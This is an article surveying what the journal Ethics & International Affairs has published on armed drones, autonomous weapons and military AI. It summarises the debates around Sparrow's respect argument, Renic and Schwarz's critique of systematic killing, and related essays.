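# The Journal Ethics &amp; International Affairs on Autonomous Weapons and AI

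## The journal and what it has published on autonomous weapons and AI

*Ethics & International Affairs* is the quarterly academic journal of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit organisation in New York. Over the past decade or so it has published a modest body of work on armed drones, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence, mostly by philosophers, lawyers and scholars of international relations. Andrew Carnegie founded the Council in 1914, and it marked its centennial with *Ethics for a Connected World* (2014), an e-book of symposia and roundtables. He also founded the similarly named Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington that has no part in the journal.

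An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and newspapers call them killer robots. An ordinary military drone is not an AWS, because a pilot on the ground decides when to fire. A decision-support system is not an AWS either, because it is software that only proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve or reject.

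Writers in the journal mostly judge such weapons by just war theory, the tradition of moral reasoning about when war is permissible and how armies may fight it. Its rules for conduct within a war are called *jus in bello*, and the law of armed conflict mirrors them. Distinction, which some authors call discrimination, permits attacks on combatants and military objects but never on civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage sought. Soldiers who have surrendered, been captured or are too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat*, and nobody may target them. Applying any of these rules takes judgement about particular people in a particular place, and much of the dispute over AWS is about whether a machine can exercise that judgement.

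### History, editors and formats

The journal first appeared in 1987. Adam Read-Brown's *Forty Volumes of Ethics & International Affairs* (2026) describes the early journal as an annual print collection for a small network of Council subscribers. The editors commissioned the articles and reviewed them internally, and the Council published the journal itself. This arrangement lasted until the early 2000s, when the editors moved towards a quarterly schedule and external peer review. Shortly afterwards they took on an outside publisher, first Wiley-Blackwell and then Cambridge University Press. The move to Cambridge coincided with the 25th-anniversary celebrations, according to the introduction to the Carnegie Council's *Interview with John Tessitore, Editor of Ethics & International Affairs Journal* (2011).

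Library records can misstate the journal's publishing history. One German catalogue entry, for Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016), gives the imprint "Oxford : Blackwell, 1987", but Blackwell had no part in the 1987 launch, and Cambridge had taken over as publisher by the time Sparrow's article appeared. The journal went fully digital in 2023, and in 2025 it made all newly published articles, essays and review essays free to read, at no cost to their authors.

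Joel Rosenthal is editor in chief and also president of the Council. Read-Brown is executive editor, and Priya Chokshi is associate editor. The journal's stated aim is to close the gap between theory and practice, and its *About* page lists "emerging technologies" among its concerns. The journal's spring 2015 guidelines contain a similar list without that item. The editorial board has twenty members, among them Allen Buchanan and Anthony F. Lang, Jr., who have both written for the journal on the regulation of weapons.

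How much scrutiny a piece received before publication depends on its format. The main formats, according to the *Submissions* page of Ethics & International Affairs, are as follows.

| Format | Contents | Outside peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | One article of 7,000 to 8,000 words | Yes, if it passes a first reading by the editors |
| Essay | 2,500 to 3,500 words on a timely subject | No, editors only |
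| Roundtable | Four to six pieces of 3,000 to 5,000 words on one topic | Normally no |
| Symposium | A lead article of 6,000 to 8,000 words with three to five shorter responses | Often, for the lead article |
| Special section | Three to six full-length articles on one topic | Yes |

The journal also publishes responses of up to 1,000 words to earlier pieces, and review essays that use two or three recent books to develop their own argument. Online exclusives appear only on the website and are more informal. Outside referees generally review features on autonomous weapons but not roundtable essays on the subject, although the *Summer 2025 (39.2)* issue contained a peer-reviewed roundtable.

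### The 2015 symposium on drones

In Spring 2015 the journal published a symposium on remotely piloted drones. In the lead article, the philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Robert O. Keohane proposed a "Drone Accountability Regime". The Carnegie Council (2015) summarised it as a scheme whose key principle is transparency and whose central agent is an ombudsperson free to investigate and publicise her findings.

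Buchanan and Keohane wrote about drones under continuous human control. They suspended judgement on fully autonomous drones because they knew too little about what such machines could do. They saw three risks in drones being cheap to use and hard to detect. A state may send drones into another state's territory without consent. It may resort to force where diplomacy or sanctions would have worked, and kill people it might have captured. It may also hit people who are not legitimate targets with less chance of being found out, because fewer soldiers and aid workers are present to report a drone strike. They did not think these risks justified a ban.

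What they wanted was an informal international body. A binding treaty seemed out of reach to them, given that the United States, Russia, China and India had all stayed out of the landmine treaty. The body would have an assembly of states, a council of non-state organisations, and the ombudsperson, who would hear complaints from victims, states, NGOs and even drone operators. Each member state would choose a published set of internal procedures and create a national body to supervise them. It would

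- publish its criteria for choosing targets, and explain how they fit the laws of war;
- let operators refuse or call off strikes that they believed unlawful, without undue penalty;
- where it lacked clear advance consent from the state on whose territory it struck, explain why within two weeks;
- keep written records of every strike, with estimates of the dead and wounded, and account for any later discrepancies.

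Nobody could compel a state to do these things. The regime would rely on reputation, pressure from civil society, and a rule that members transfer drone technology only to other members.

The political scientist Neta C. Crawford objected to Buchanan and Keohane's premises. She saw no compelling logic in regulating drones but not the wider practice of targeted killing, since the United States was also killing suspected terrorists with cruise missiles and special forces. She also thought they had taken the precision of drones for granted by comparing them with conventional war, which can make drones look discriminating. She argued that the relevant comparison is with other ways of killing a chosen individual, such as a commando raid. She cited figures from the *Long War Journal*, which she considered likely to undercount civilian deaths. It recorded 107 strikes in Yemen between 2002 and late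 2014 that killed 105 civilians and 538 militants, or about one civilian in every six people killed. For Pakistan, estimates of the civilian share ranged from 5 percent to 25 percent depending on who was counting. She would have started with accountability inside the United States, then the only country using drones for targeted killing.

In *The Informal Regulation of Drones and the Formal Legal Regulation of War* (2015), Janina Dill asked how informal norms for drones would fit with the binding law that already covers them. If the new norms are weaker than the law, they undercut it. If they are stricter, states are less likely to accept them, and someone has to explain why drones alone deserve the stricter standard. If they match the law, they look redundant. A good argument that drones are unique would justify a stricter standard, but the more unusual drones are, the less a drone regime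 helps regulate war in general. Much the same puzzle applies to autonomous weapons, since anyone who proposes a special rule for them has to explain what makes them special.

David Whetham, in *Targeted Killing* (2015), welcomed the proposal but thought that the public was probably not objecting to drones themselves. He argued that many people dislike targeted killing because it resembles assassination, and that using a drone does not make an operation a targeted killing. In their rejoinder, Buchanan and Keohane stressed that the details were open to dispute and that they had never guaranteed political feasibility. They had wanted an "experimentalist" regime that members could revise as circumstances changed.

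### From killer robots to machine learning

The journal turned to weapons that choose their own targets in 2016. Sparrow's feature on whether such weapons deny respect to the enemy appeared in the spring issue, and a response by Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves followed in the fall, with a rejoinder from Sparrow. On 3 October the editors gathered these pieces online under the title *The Ethics of Autonomous Weapon Systems (aka Killer Robots)* (2016). They added an interview with Sparrow and a report by Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer on that April's experts' meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The exchange was worth collecting, but four of the five items concern Sparrow's argument, so the collection is not a survey of the field.

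Three years later, the journal published a roundtable on AI in general in its *Summer 2019 (33.2)* issue. The six essays cover subjects including human rights, economic development, global health and the Arctic, and only Amandeep Singh Gill's has security in its title. Heather M. Roff held that AI systems should never count as moral agents and can have neither rights nor duties. By contrast, Steven Livingston and Mathias Risse, in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019), supposed that machines might become superintelligent, though they acknowledged that the feasibility of this is contested, and asked what humans and such machines would owe each other. In 2021, the journal published an essay by Hendrik Schopmans and Jelena Cupać on the politics of "ethical AI".

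Two consecutive issues then covered the subject. *From the Editors* (2023) introduces the summer issue, built around a symposium on Cécile Fabre's book about the ethics of espionage. In it, Alex Leveringhaus drew cautionary lessons from armed conflict for the use of technology in spying and counterintelligence. Juan Espindola, who organised the symposium, wrote about facial recognition in war and its bearing on mass surveillance and mass atrocity. The issue also has a review essay by Zeynep Pamuk on AI and the problem of judgement. The fall issue has a six-essay roundtable on the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons, and *New Issue* (2023) lists its contributors. That issue also includes Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz's feature on systematic killing.

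For the 40th volume, in 2026, the editors asked authors of some of the journal's most cited pieces to write new essays that start from their earlier ones, on subjects "from climate justice to AI in warfare". The series opened with climate justice. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* closely fits this brief and moves from autonomous weapons to entire autonomous military operations. The *Spring 2026 (40.1)* issue also has a special section on the experience of war, with an article on the intellectual inheritance of machine learning.

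The Carnegie Council's *Ethics & International Affairs Journal* page lists the headline topics of ten consecutive issues, from Summer 2023 to Fall 2025. AI or autonomous weapons feature in only the first two. In 2024 the main subjects were the war in Ukraine, international order, solar geoengineering and UN peacekeeping. In 2025 they were migration policy, the intervention in Afghanistan, global governance in hard times, and democracies and political violence.

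A few pieces in those years covered related subjects. *New Issue* (2024) lists pieces in the spring issue by Christian Enemark on Ukraine's use of drones and by Lonneke Peperkamp on technology and the "civilianization" of warfare. *From the Editors* (2024) mentions a feature in the summer issue by Benoît Pelopidas and Renic on the politics of nuclear weapons and armed drones. Still, the journal covers international ethics in general and returns to military AI every few years, usually because someone has organised a roundtable or an earlier article has drawn a reply.

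### Who speaks for whom

An article in the journal that calls for a ban on autonomous weapons expresses its author's views and is not a statement by the Carnegie Council, even though the journal belongs to the Council. The same applies to articles by board members, such as Buchanan and Lang. The Council's video channel carries a general disclaimer that the views expressed are those of the speakers or authors and do not necessarily reflect the Council's.

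The Carnegie Council also runs AI programmes separate from the journal, with different staff and guests. *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2023) is a Council podcast episode in which Anja Kaspersen interviews the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* is a panel about the race to build artificial general intelligence, part of the Council's keynote events series. Neither went through the journal's editors or referees.

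The editors have said little in their own name. Introducing the killer-robots collection in 2016, they noted a growing debate about "whether and how these weapons should be used" and said the journal was committed to furthering it. Ten years later, Read-Brown put AI first among the technological developments that the editors of 1987 could not have foreseen, and mentioned its reach into "decisions of life and death in warfare". He set out ethical pluralism as his guiding principle. He compared ethical frameworks to old explorers' maps, each with blank spots and misplaced coastlines, and said an editor does best to lay them on top of one another.

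Neither text takes a side on whether states should ban autonomous weapons. Rosenthal has been more willing to take a side on nuclear arms. In a 2024 op-ed for *Politico*, which the Carnegie Council includes in its *Articles & Reports*, he calls a recommitment to arms control a moral imperative.

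## Whether killing by machine denies respect to the enemy

In his 2016 article, Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, tried to show that the ethical case for letting weapons choose their own targets is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in some settings. He also wanted to defend the widespread feeling that there is something wrong with it, and the two aims are in tension.

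He defines an AWS as a weapon that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. It must also be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what or whom it will attack, and why. This definition is narrower than the usual one because the uncertainty condition excludes merely automatic weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

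Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons. Remote piloting uses a lot of satellite bandwidth, an enemy can jam the link or attack the satellites, and a submarine has to stay silent to survive. Air combat may also become too fast for human reactions. Keeping a person in charge therefore gives up some of the weapon's military advantages.

### Arkin's case for robots, and what Sparrow said against it

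Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who has worked on developing these systems, argued that robots might one day obey the rules of war better than soldiers do. A robot can take more risks to confirm a target before firing. It may have better sensors and combine information faster. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not share the biases that distort human decisions. Arkin's argument requires only that robots do better than real soldiers, and he pointed to the attitudes and conduct of American soldiers in Iraq. Sparrow accepted that this evidence was persuasive.

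Sparrow replied that Arkin underestimated how hard it is to tell who is a legitimate target. A machine has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while both it and the target are moving. Even if it can, recognising a weapon is not enough to identify a legitimate target. In many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, neutral peacekeepers may be nearby, and children climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because how many civilian deaths an attacker may knowingly cause depends on what the attack is for, what other means are available, and whether the chance will come again. In 2016 Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer making such judgments without human-level general intelligence.

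Surrender raises a similar problem. Engineers could teach a robot to recognise a white flag, and soldiers could carry electronic "surrender beacons". But a badly wounded soldier who has had no chance to surrender may look just like one lying in ambush. A warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew busy keeping it afloat, may look on radar like one that can still fight.

The law requires less here than Sparrow does. Nathan G. Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), points out that it protects soldiers who *clearly express* an intention to surrender. Machines can already recognise the usual signs, such as laying down arms and raising hands. The law also protects the wounded where an attacker should recognise their condition, and it holds an infantryman clearing a trench to a higher standard than a pilot overhead. This seems a good answer to the legal objection,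 but it is less satisfactory morally, because a robot with poor sensors might kill a wounded man in the trench whom a soldier in the same place would have spared.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would make the weapon follow the relevant rules. Sparrow thought this rested on an impoverished picture of ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. He argued that an agent has to apply concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy to tell murder from lawful killing. Understanding why murder is a great evil requires even more, because the meaning of murder depends on a network of moral and emotional responses.

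This objection may ask too much of Arkin, who needed a machine to comply with the laws of war but didn't need it to grasp the evil of murder. Jenkins and Purves thought that advances in machine learning had made the worry about understanding moot. They cited AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Watson, which plays a television quiz, as machines that outperformed people whether or not they understood what they were doing. A decade of further progress has supported their view, and it would be unwise to rest a case against AWS on what computers cannot do. However, there is no agreed way to score whether twenty civilian deaths are excessive, as there is for a game.

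Arkin also suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in. Other writers proposed that the robot should call for instructions whenever its programming could not resolve a case. Sparrow objected that, in practice, a weapon that has to call for instructions loses its speed and its ability to work without a radio link. He also argued that a machine which cannot judge ethical questions reliably cannot reliably judge when a question is beyond its ability. That argument is slightly too quick, because designers could draw up a short list of clear cases and have the weapon refer everything else to a person. But the machine would still have to recognise that a case belonged on the list, and the example of the tank in the playground shows how it could get that wrong.

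### Submarines, cities and the number of dead

Sparrow conceded that most of these difficulties arise in crowded and ambiguous places, and that some wars are fought elsewhere. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and aircraft, air defences, tanks and artillery mostly have distinctive shapes or radar and infrared signatures. If commanders confined an AWS to targets of this kind within a marked-out "kill box", it might be very reliable, perhaps more so than a person, though recognising a disabled enemy would remain a serious problem. He saw no prospect of lawful use in cities or against insurgents for the foreseeable future. But by accepting that an AWS could discriminate in some settings, he gave up one of the campaigners' main arguments, that such weapons are *inherently* indiscriminate.

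Arkin could now say that a robot is the better choice if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Sparrow answered with an example in which one force kills twenty civilians for every hundred combatants, while others in similar circumstances typically kill thirty. Someone who judges by results alone has to prefer the first force. Yet if it killed those twenty people deliberately or negligently, it cannot justify itself by pointing out that other forces kill thirty. Sparrow suggested that the standard for protecting civilians from such attacks is perfection. It is reasonable to demand this of soldiers because they are able and free to comply, even though they seldom do.

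The example shows that comparison with someone worse does not excuse a wrong, but it is less help to a commander when every available weapon will kill some civilians. In a case Wood describes, an enemy command centre in a city has between five and ten civilians inside, and the target is important enough for proportionality to allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law requires the commander to send the drone, unless there is an overriding military need to keep it for another mission.

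To resist this, Sparrow would have to say that sending a machine that will single out a cleaner and shoot him is negligent in a way that bombing the cleaner is not. That view has some merit, but it would be hard to justify to the civilians who would survive a drone attack but die in a bombing.

Some supporters of AWS appeal to consent instead of numbers. Brian Williams had argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow called this a red herring because these people probably bear no responsibility for the war and are choosing which of two forces will endanger their lives. Preferring the drones may be rational, but a preference forced on them in this way hardly justifies using the drones.

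In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (2016), Sparrow argued that firebombing a kindergarten would be wrong even if it terrified an enemy into surrender and saved lives overall. He added that anyone who accepts consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and also grants an opponent an imaginary technology with no drawbacks will end up accepting any conclusion. That warning is fair when applied to Arkin's robots of the future, but it has less force against a weapon whose error rate an army has measured.

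### What a soldier owes the person he kills

None of this explains what is wrong with an *accurate* AWS, so Sparrow turned to Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that the rules on conduct in war make sense only as absolute rules, and he derived them from a broadly Kantian principle of respect for persons. What one person intentionally does to another should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation", and the other person should be able to recognise himself as the object of that attitude. Killing can pass this test, since otherwise the principle would forbid war. A soldier passes it if he fires at a man because the man is fighting, and would not have fired had the man been a civilian, because he has then treated his enemy as someone who might have had a right not to be attacked.

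When a robot does the killing, nobody stands in that relation to the dead man, because no person decided whether he should live or die. If this argument worked, it would condemn every AWS, however accurate. Sparrow thought it captured what most people find disturbing about killer robots.

But Sparrow did not think he could rely on it. Unless a robot is a moral agent, it makes at least as much sense to call it a tool. In that case the killer is the officer who launched it, and the relation holds between her and the people she means to kill. She does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or one who lays a landmine. If respect is possible with those weapons, it is not clear why it would be impossible with an AWS. Sparrow noticed that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about mines and missiles.

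An autonomous weapon can be something between a killer and a tool. The more its makers praise it for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out somebody's intention. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer for an atrocity committed by such a machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Where there is such a gap, it is implausible that the commander was acknowledging the humanity of the people her machine killed.

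By 2016, though, Sparrow suspected that this argument depends on a stronger sense of autonomy than his own definition provides. At least some of the weapons then in development seemed to him to have no agency. Jenkins and Purves added that the problem of assigning responsibility was not new. They suggested that using machines might even have an advantage, because on one view armies exploit soldiers by making them bear moral responsibility.

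So Sparrow fell back on what an officer *expresses* by sending a robot, which he compared to how people treat the dead. Mutilating a corpse causes the enemy no suffering, yet most people regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time, but the duty to respect the dead changes much less. Sparrow argued that public revulsion at killer robots likewise shows that people understand their use as disrespectful, and so the officer does have a relation, a disrespectful one, to the people she kills.

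This also gave him a reply to a common defence of AWS, that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow pointed out that someone who launches an AWS is not launching Hellfire missiles. If defenders of AWS connect the officer to her victims by treating the robot as her means of killing, others can ask whether that means is acceptable.

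He conceded that the result is weaker than critics of AWS might like, since it depends on social expectations that have moral force only because people share them, but he thought it strong enough for a treaty. Respect for the enemy is fundamental to the ethics of war, even where convention settles what respect requires. Bans on chemical weapons and cluster munitions also came only after a period of moral argument. And because the wrong lies in using the weapon and not in its effects, there is no need to wait to see how well AWS perform. He claimed that the strength of public feeling justifies *trying* to establish a prohibition.

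### Is the difference real?

Jenkins and Purves answered that the contrast between AWS and accepted weapons is illusory, so it cannot support a moral difference. They seem to be right about the relation between killer and killed, and Sparrow's example of the missile officer had already supplied much of the argument. Anyone who keeps the original objection must either treat the robot as an agent or also reject cruise missiles and much artillery.

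They also argued that respect can be a reason to use an AWS. If an army is permitted to send soldiers on a mission, and an AWS would cause fewer civilian casualties, then sending the AWS is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. Sparrow was mainly concerned with enemy soldiers, and this does not show that the robot respects those it kills. But civilians are persons too, so it is hard to exclude them from an argument based on respect for persons.

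Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some means of war are *mala in se*, evil in themselves. The usual examples are poison gas, fragmenting bullets and rape. Philosophers often say that such weapons cannot satisfy distinction or proportionality, but Sparrow argued that almost any weapon can satisfy them somewhere. For example, an army can lay anti-personnel mines around a fixed installation, mark them, and fence civilians out. He added that if a weapon were evil only because it broke those rules, the extra category would be redundant, since the rules would already forbid the weapon's use. He was also unconvinced by appeals to the suffering that a weapon causes, since permitted weapons also cause terrible suffering.

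He conceded in a note that only the most hard-line moralist would refuse to use an evil weapon however many lives were at stake. He suggested it would be more precise to say that using such a weapon would be a moral tragedy even if it saved lives. That position is sensible, but it weakens the label "evil", because a commander could agree that sending the robot is a tragedy and still send it.

If the other explanations of *mala in se* fail, disrespect is the obvious one left. But that does not show that AWS belong in the category. To show that, Sparrow still needed the public's revulsion, and his evidence for it is weak. In the interview he mentioned people's discomfort a few weeks earlier, when American police killed someone with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot. That robot was not autonomous, as he acknowledged. If people recoil from robots of any kind, their reaction counts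 as much against some remotely controlled machines that his definition excludes as against weapons that choose their own targets.

In 2022, the philosopher Richard Dean raised a different doubt about the polling. Sparrow had relied mainly on a 2013 American survey in which 55 percent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. That survey did not record their reasons, and they might have been worried about reliability or opposed to war in general. A 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch did record reasons. About 61 percent of its respondents were opposed, and two thirds of those said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean estimated that perhaps 40 percent of all respondents felt something like moral unease, which falls short of "most people".

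Dean granted the revulsion for the sake of argument and asked how much it should weigh. Jenkins and Purves had held that public attitudes count for little unless there are good moral reasons behind them. Dean disagreed, giving the example of a nation that believes copper defiles the soul and begs its enemy to use bullets without any. If other bullets work as well, the enemy has some reason to agree, even if the belief is superstition. But that reason is slight, and it is outweighed if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Dean concluded that respect for conventions is a real duty but usually a weak one, because it rests on a deeper respect for persons, which also requires armies to save lives.

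Sparrow could use the example of corpses again, since the ban on mutilating them is also a matter of convention and nobody thinks it trivial. But armies lose almost nothing by observing that ban, whereas a ban on AWS might lead to more deaths, at least in the restricted settings where Sparrow himself thought robots could outperform people. Convention is therefore a respectable reason for a treaty if AWS would save few or no civilians, but it seems too weak to justify a ban by itself if they would save many.

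Conventions also change. The interviewer for Ethics & International Affairs reminded Sparrow that people were still debating a ban on submarines in 1922, and he agreed that the public might likewise lose its horror of robots. He took this as a reason to entrench the feeling in law while it lasts. But if sending a robot is wrong partly because people see it as disrespectful, it becomes less wrong as they stop seeing it that way. He would need another reason to preserve the attitude, and the 2016 article does not really give one.

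Jenkins and Purves later returned to the basis of these worries with Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They asked whether the objections to AWS differ from those to long-distance weapons that people guide, and said that critics had struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

### The article ten years on

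Writers still cite the 2016 article, though not always for its main argument. Wood lists it among works which object that AWS cannot recognise the cues that separate civilians from combatants, or fighters from the wounded. Sparrow did make that objection about cities, but he also held that AWS are not inherently indiscriminate, which is close to Wood's own conclusion. Wood also cites the article for the broad definition of an AWS, which includes the guns that protect ships from missiles, although Sparrow wrote his uncertainty clause to exclude them. Some of their disagreement is therefore about which weapons they have in mind.

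Wood also says that an AWS does not act and only "executes processes" for the person who deploys it. If so, the robot is a tool, and the argument that nobody decided does not apply. The argument about what an officer expresses by sending the robot would still apply. Wood's article is about distinction and does not address that argument.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* extends the discussion to decision-support systems. It suggests that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. When software advises but a person makes the decision to kill, the killing still respects the enemy. How much must depend on how carefully that person examines what the software proposes.

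Judged by the 2016 argument, Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* takes a large step when it moves to whole military operations. A robot can count as a tool only if some officer uses it to attack somebody. If software also planned the operation and chose when to launch, it would be much harder to say who that officer was.

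## Whether machines can make killing more ethical

Arkin defends robots partly by arguing that they feel no fear or anger, and so should commit fewer crimes than soldiers. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) dispute the underlying assumption that violence without emotion is morally better. They argue that some of the worst killing in modern history was calm and well organised, and that AWS reproduce much of what was wrong with it.

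The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported in 2021 that AWS could improve compliance with the laws of war if their makers and users took proper care. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues suggested that AWS could spare soldiers the moral injury of killing. Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller defend AWS as instruments that carry out human decisions. Renic and Schwarz call this last view true but incomplete. Engineers train a learning system instead of writing out all its rules, the system improves by making errors, and in war those errors kill people. Frequent updates also make it hard to verify that the weapon in the field is as safe as the one that passed the tests. The debate with Heller continued in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which ran a symposium on his defence of AWS that included a reply by Schwarz and Renic (2025), *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic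 Reason*.

### Systematic killing and its history

Renic and Schwarz are concerned about "intensified systematization", by which they mean violence dominated by calculation, classification and optimisation for killing. They do not object to organisation itself, which all armies have. In the episodes they describe, officials sort people into a category and treat everyone in it as an enemy. Each participant then does a small part of the killing, often without hatred.

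In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives like a sporting shoot. They measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and removed the civilians who might have fed the guerrillas. In the Nazi camps, inmates wore coloured triangles that marked them as Jews, political prisoners, homosexuals and so on. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, formerly of the Ford Motor Company, ran the war by numbers, chiefly the body count. This gave units a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes could be a suspect. The most recent case is the American drone programme, which began by targeting senior terrorists and slid towards people of little importance. One intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and saw the person as just a "selector".

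Renic and Schwarz insist that they are not morally equating AWS with genocide. They use the extreme cases to show a process that also occurs in milder forms, and they think this process harms both the people it targets and the people who carry it out.

The harm to targets comes from how a machine identifies them. An image-recognition system receives a picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. It learns from labelled examples which features go with which label, then assigns a new picture to a category with some percentage of confidence. If the category is "enemy" and the data include a person's movements and contacts, he may die because of a statistical pattern that has little to do with who he is or what he intends. For Renic and Schwarz, this process is the affront to human dignity, so their objection holds even if a piloted drone could have fired the same missile.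 Sparrow had ended up basing a similar complaint on public revulsion. Their version instead depends on machines being unable to weigh everything that makes a person liable to attack, and claims about what machines cannot do can quickly become outdated.

For the harm to those who kill, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary inhibitions against violence weaken. He named three processes:

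- authorization, in which a legitimate authority orders or tolerates the killing and people stop feeling that the decision is theirs;
- routinization, in which the work becomes a series of small procedures with few occasions to raise a moral question;
- dehumanization, which strips the victims of human status and also leaves the perpetrator no longer acting on his own values.

Renic and Schwarz find all three in the use of AWS. The machine itself acquires authority because operators rarely understand its calculations and tend to trust them, which psychologists call automation bias. A supervisor with a few seconds to veto an attack may know too little to do so. The system reduces doubtful cases, where a soldier might have hesitated, to scores above or below a threshold.

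### How far the analogy goes

The history does show that removing passion is not enough to prevent atrocity. Vietnam is the most useful example, since McNamara was not trying to exterminate anyone. He adopted an easily counted measure of progress that rewarded killing the wrong people. An army that judged its autonomous weapons by the number of targets they destroyed could make the same mistake much faster.

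But in the Boer War and the camps, the authorities meant to harm innocent people, and the system did this efficiently. Efficiency in a lawful purpose is not obviously bad. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that existing AWS are made for narrow tasks. The Harpy, for example, circles over a limited area looking for enemy radars. It may well kill a radar's crew, but its targets are not people in a despised category. Renic and Schwarz themselves think their objection is most serious in cities and in counterterrorism, which is also where Sparrow thought AWS could not be used lawfully.

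Vietnam is also a mixed case. The body count policy came from an office, but the men who fired were often frightened, and many had come to hate the people around them. A robot does not want a medal for its body count, but the officer who sets its threshold might, so this reply works only if somebody is checking the officer.

Two of Renic and Schwarz's own notes support the opposing side. In one, they report that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, an error that better sensors might reduce. In the other, they concede that dehumanization in the drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy with the target and psychological strain. This makes it harder to argue that technology deadens the conscience of its users.

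They answer such comparisons by saying that people constantly fall short of moral standards, whereas AWS lack the *capacity* to meet them. It is not clear why this difference should matter to the victim, since a soldier's capacity for mercy does not help the person he shoots.

### What judgment adds to calculation

*Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (Pamuk, 2023) raises much the same difficulty in a more general form. The essay reviews two books, neither of them mainly about war: *The Political Philosophy of AI*, by Mark Coeckelbergh, and *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brian Cantwell Smith.

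Smith distinguishes judgment from what he calls reckoning, which is the manipulation of symbols without any commitment to whether the world is as the symbols represent it. Judgment is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". It requires a system to tell an object from its representation, and to care about the difference because something is at stake. More calculation does not produce either ability. Like Renic and Schwarz, Smith distrusts machine decisions, but he considers dispassion part of good judgment. His objection is that the machine has no stake in being right.

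Pamuk likes this as an ideal but doubts that it settles when to use AI. People tend to redefine intelligence to exclude what machines can do, and feats of mental arithmetic were a sign of genius until machines could perform them. People also often fall short of Smith's ideal. To justify keeping a human in the loop, she says, we need to know how often people exercise judgment well and whether their failures do more damage than the machine's. For a utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best results, moral choice is already a kind of calculation, and a computer might be better at it.

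She finds a more promising boundary in Coeckelbergh, who follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt in thinking that political judgment means imagining a shared world from other people's points of view. Pamuk infers that political decisions need judgment, while purely technical ones need only reckoning. By that test, recognising a radar is technical, and deciding how many civilian lives a bridge is worth is political. People disagree about the second question because they disagree about what matters, and a more capable machine would not remove that disagreement. This seems a better reason to doubt that proportionality can be reduced to calculation than any claim about what computers cannot do. But it does not rule out AWS, because a commander could answer the political question beforehand and have the weapon apply the answer.

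### Ethics as code and ethics as identity

*The Intellectual Inheritance of Machine Learning and the Ethics of Algorithmic War* appeared in *Ethics & International Affairs* in spring 2026, in a special section on the experience of war. It is almost certainly by Sian Troath, whom the journal lists among the section's contributors and who has written on military AI before. The inheritance is roughly the Newtonian and Cartesian picture of the world as a mechanism that follows calculable laws and of the mind as a reasoner standing outside it. The article argues that this inheritance strengthens two existing habits in thinking about war.

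"Ethics as code" in its extreme form tries to quantify ethics. Arkin's ethical governor, which was supposed to make a weapon follow the rules of war, seems a clear example. "Ethics as identity" reduces a complicated moral debate to the belief that "we" are ethical and the "other" is not. Both approaches obscure the experience of war, especially for the people it is inflicted on. The article therefore argues that scholars should focus on that experience, along with the experience of those who create the conditions for war.

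In an earlier paper on British, American and Australian military documents, Troath had similarly found that official talk of "trustworthy" AI draws attention to whether the system is reliable and away from whom the armed forces will use it against, and for what purpose. Wolfendale's *Collateral Voices*, a companion article in the special section, argues that law and policy, as well as scholarship, should give priority to civilian perspectives.

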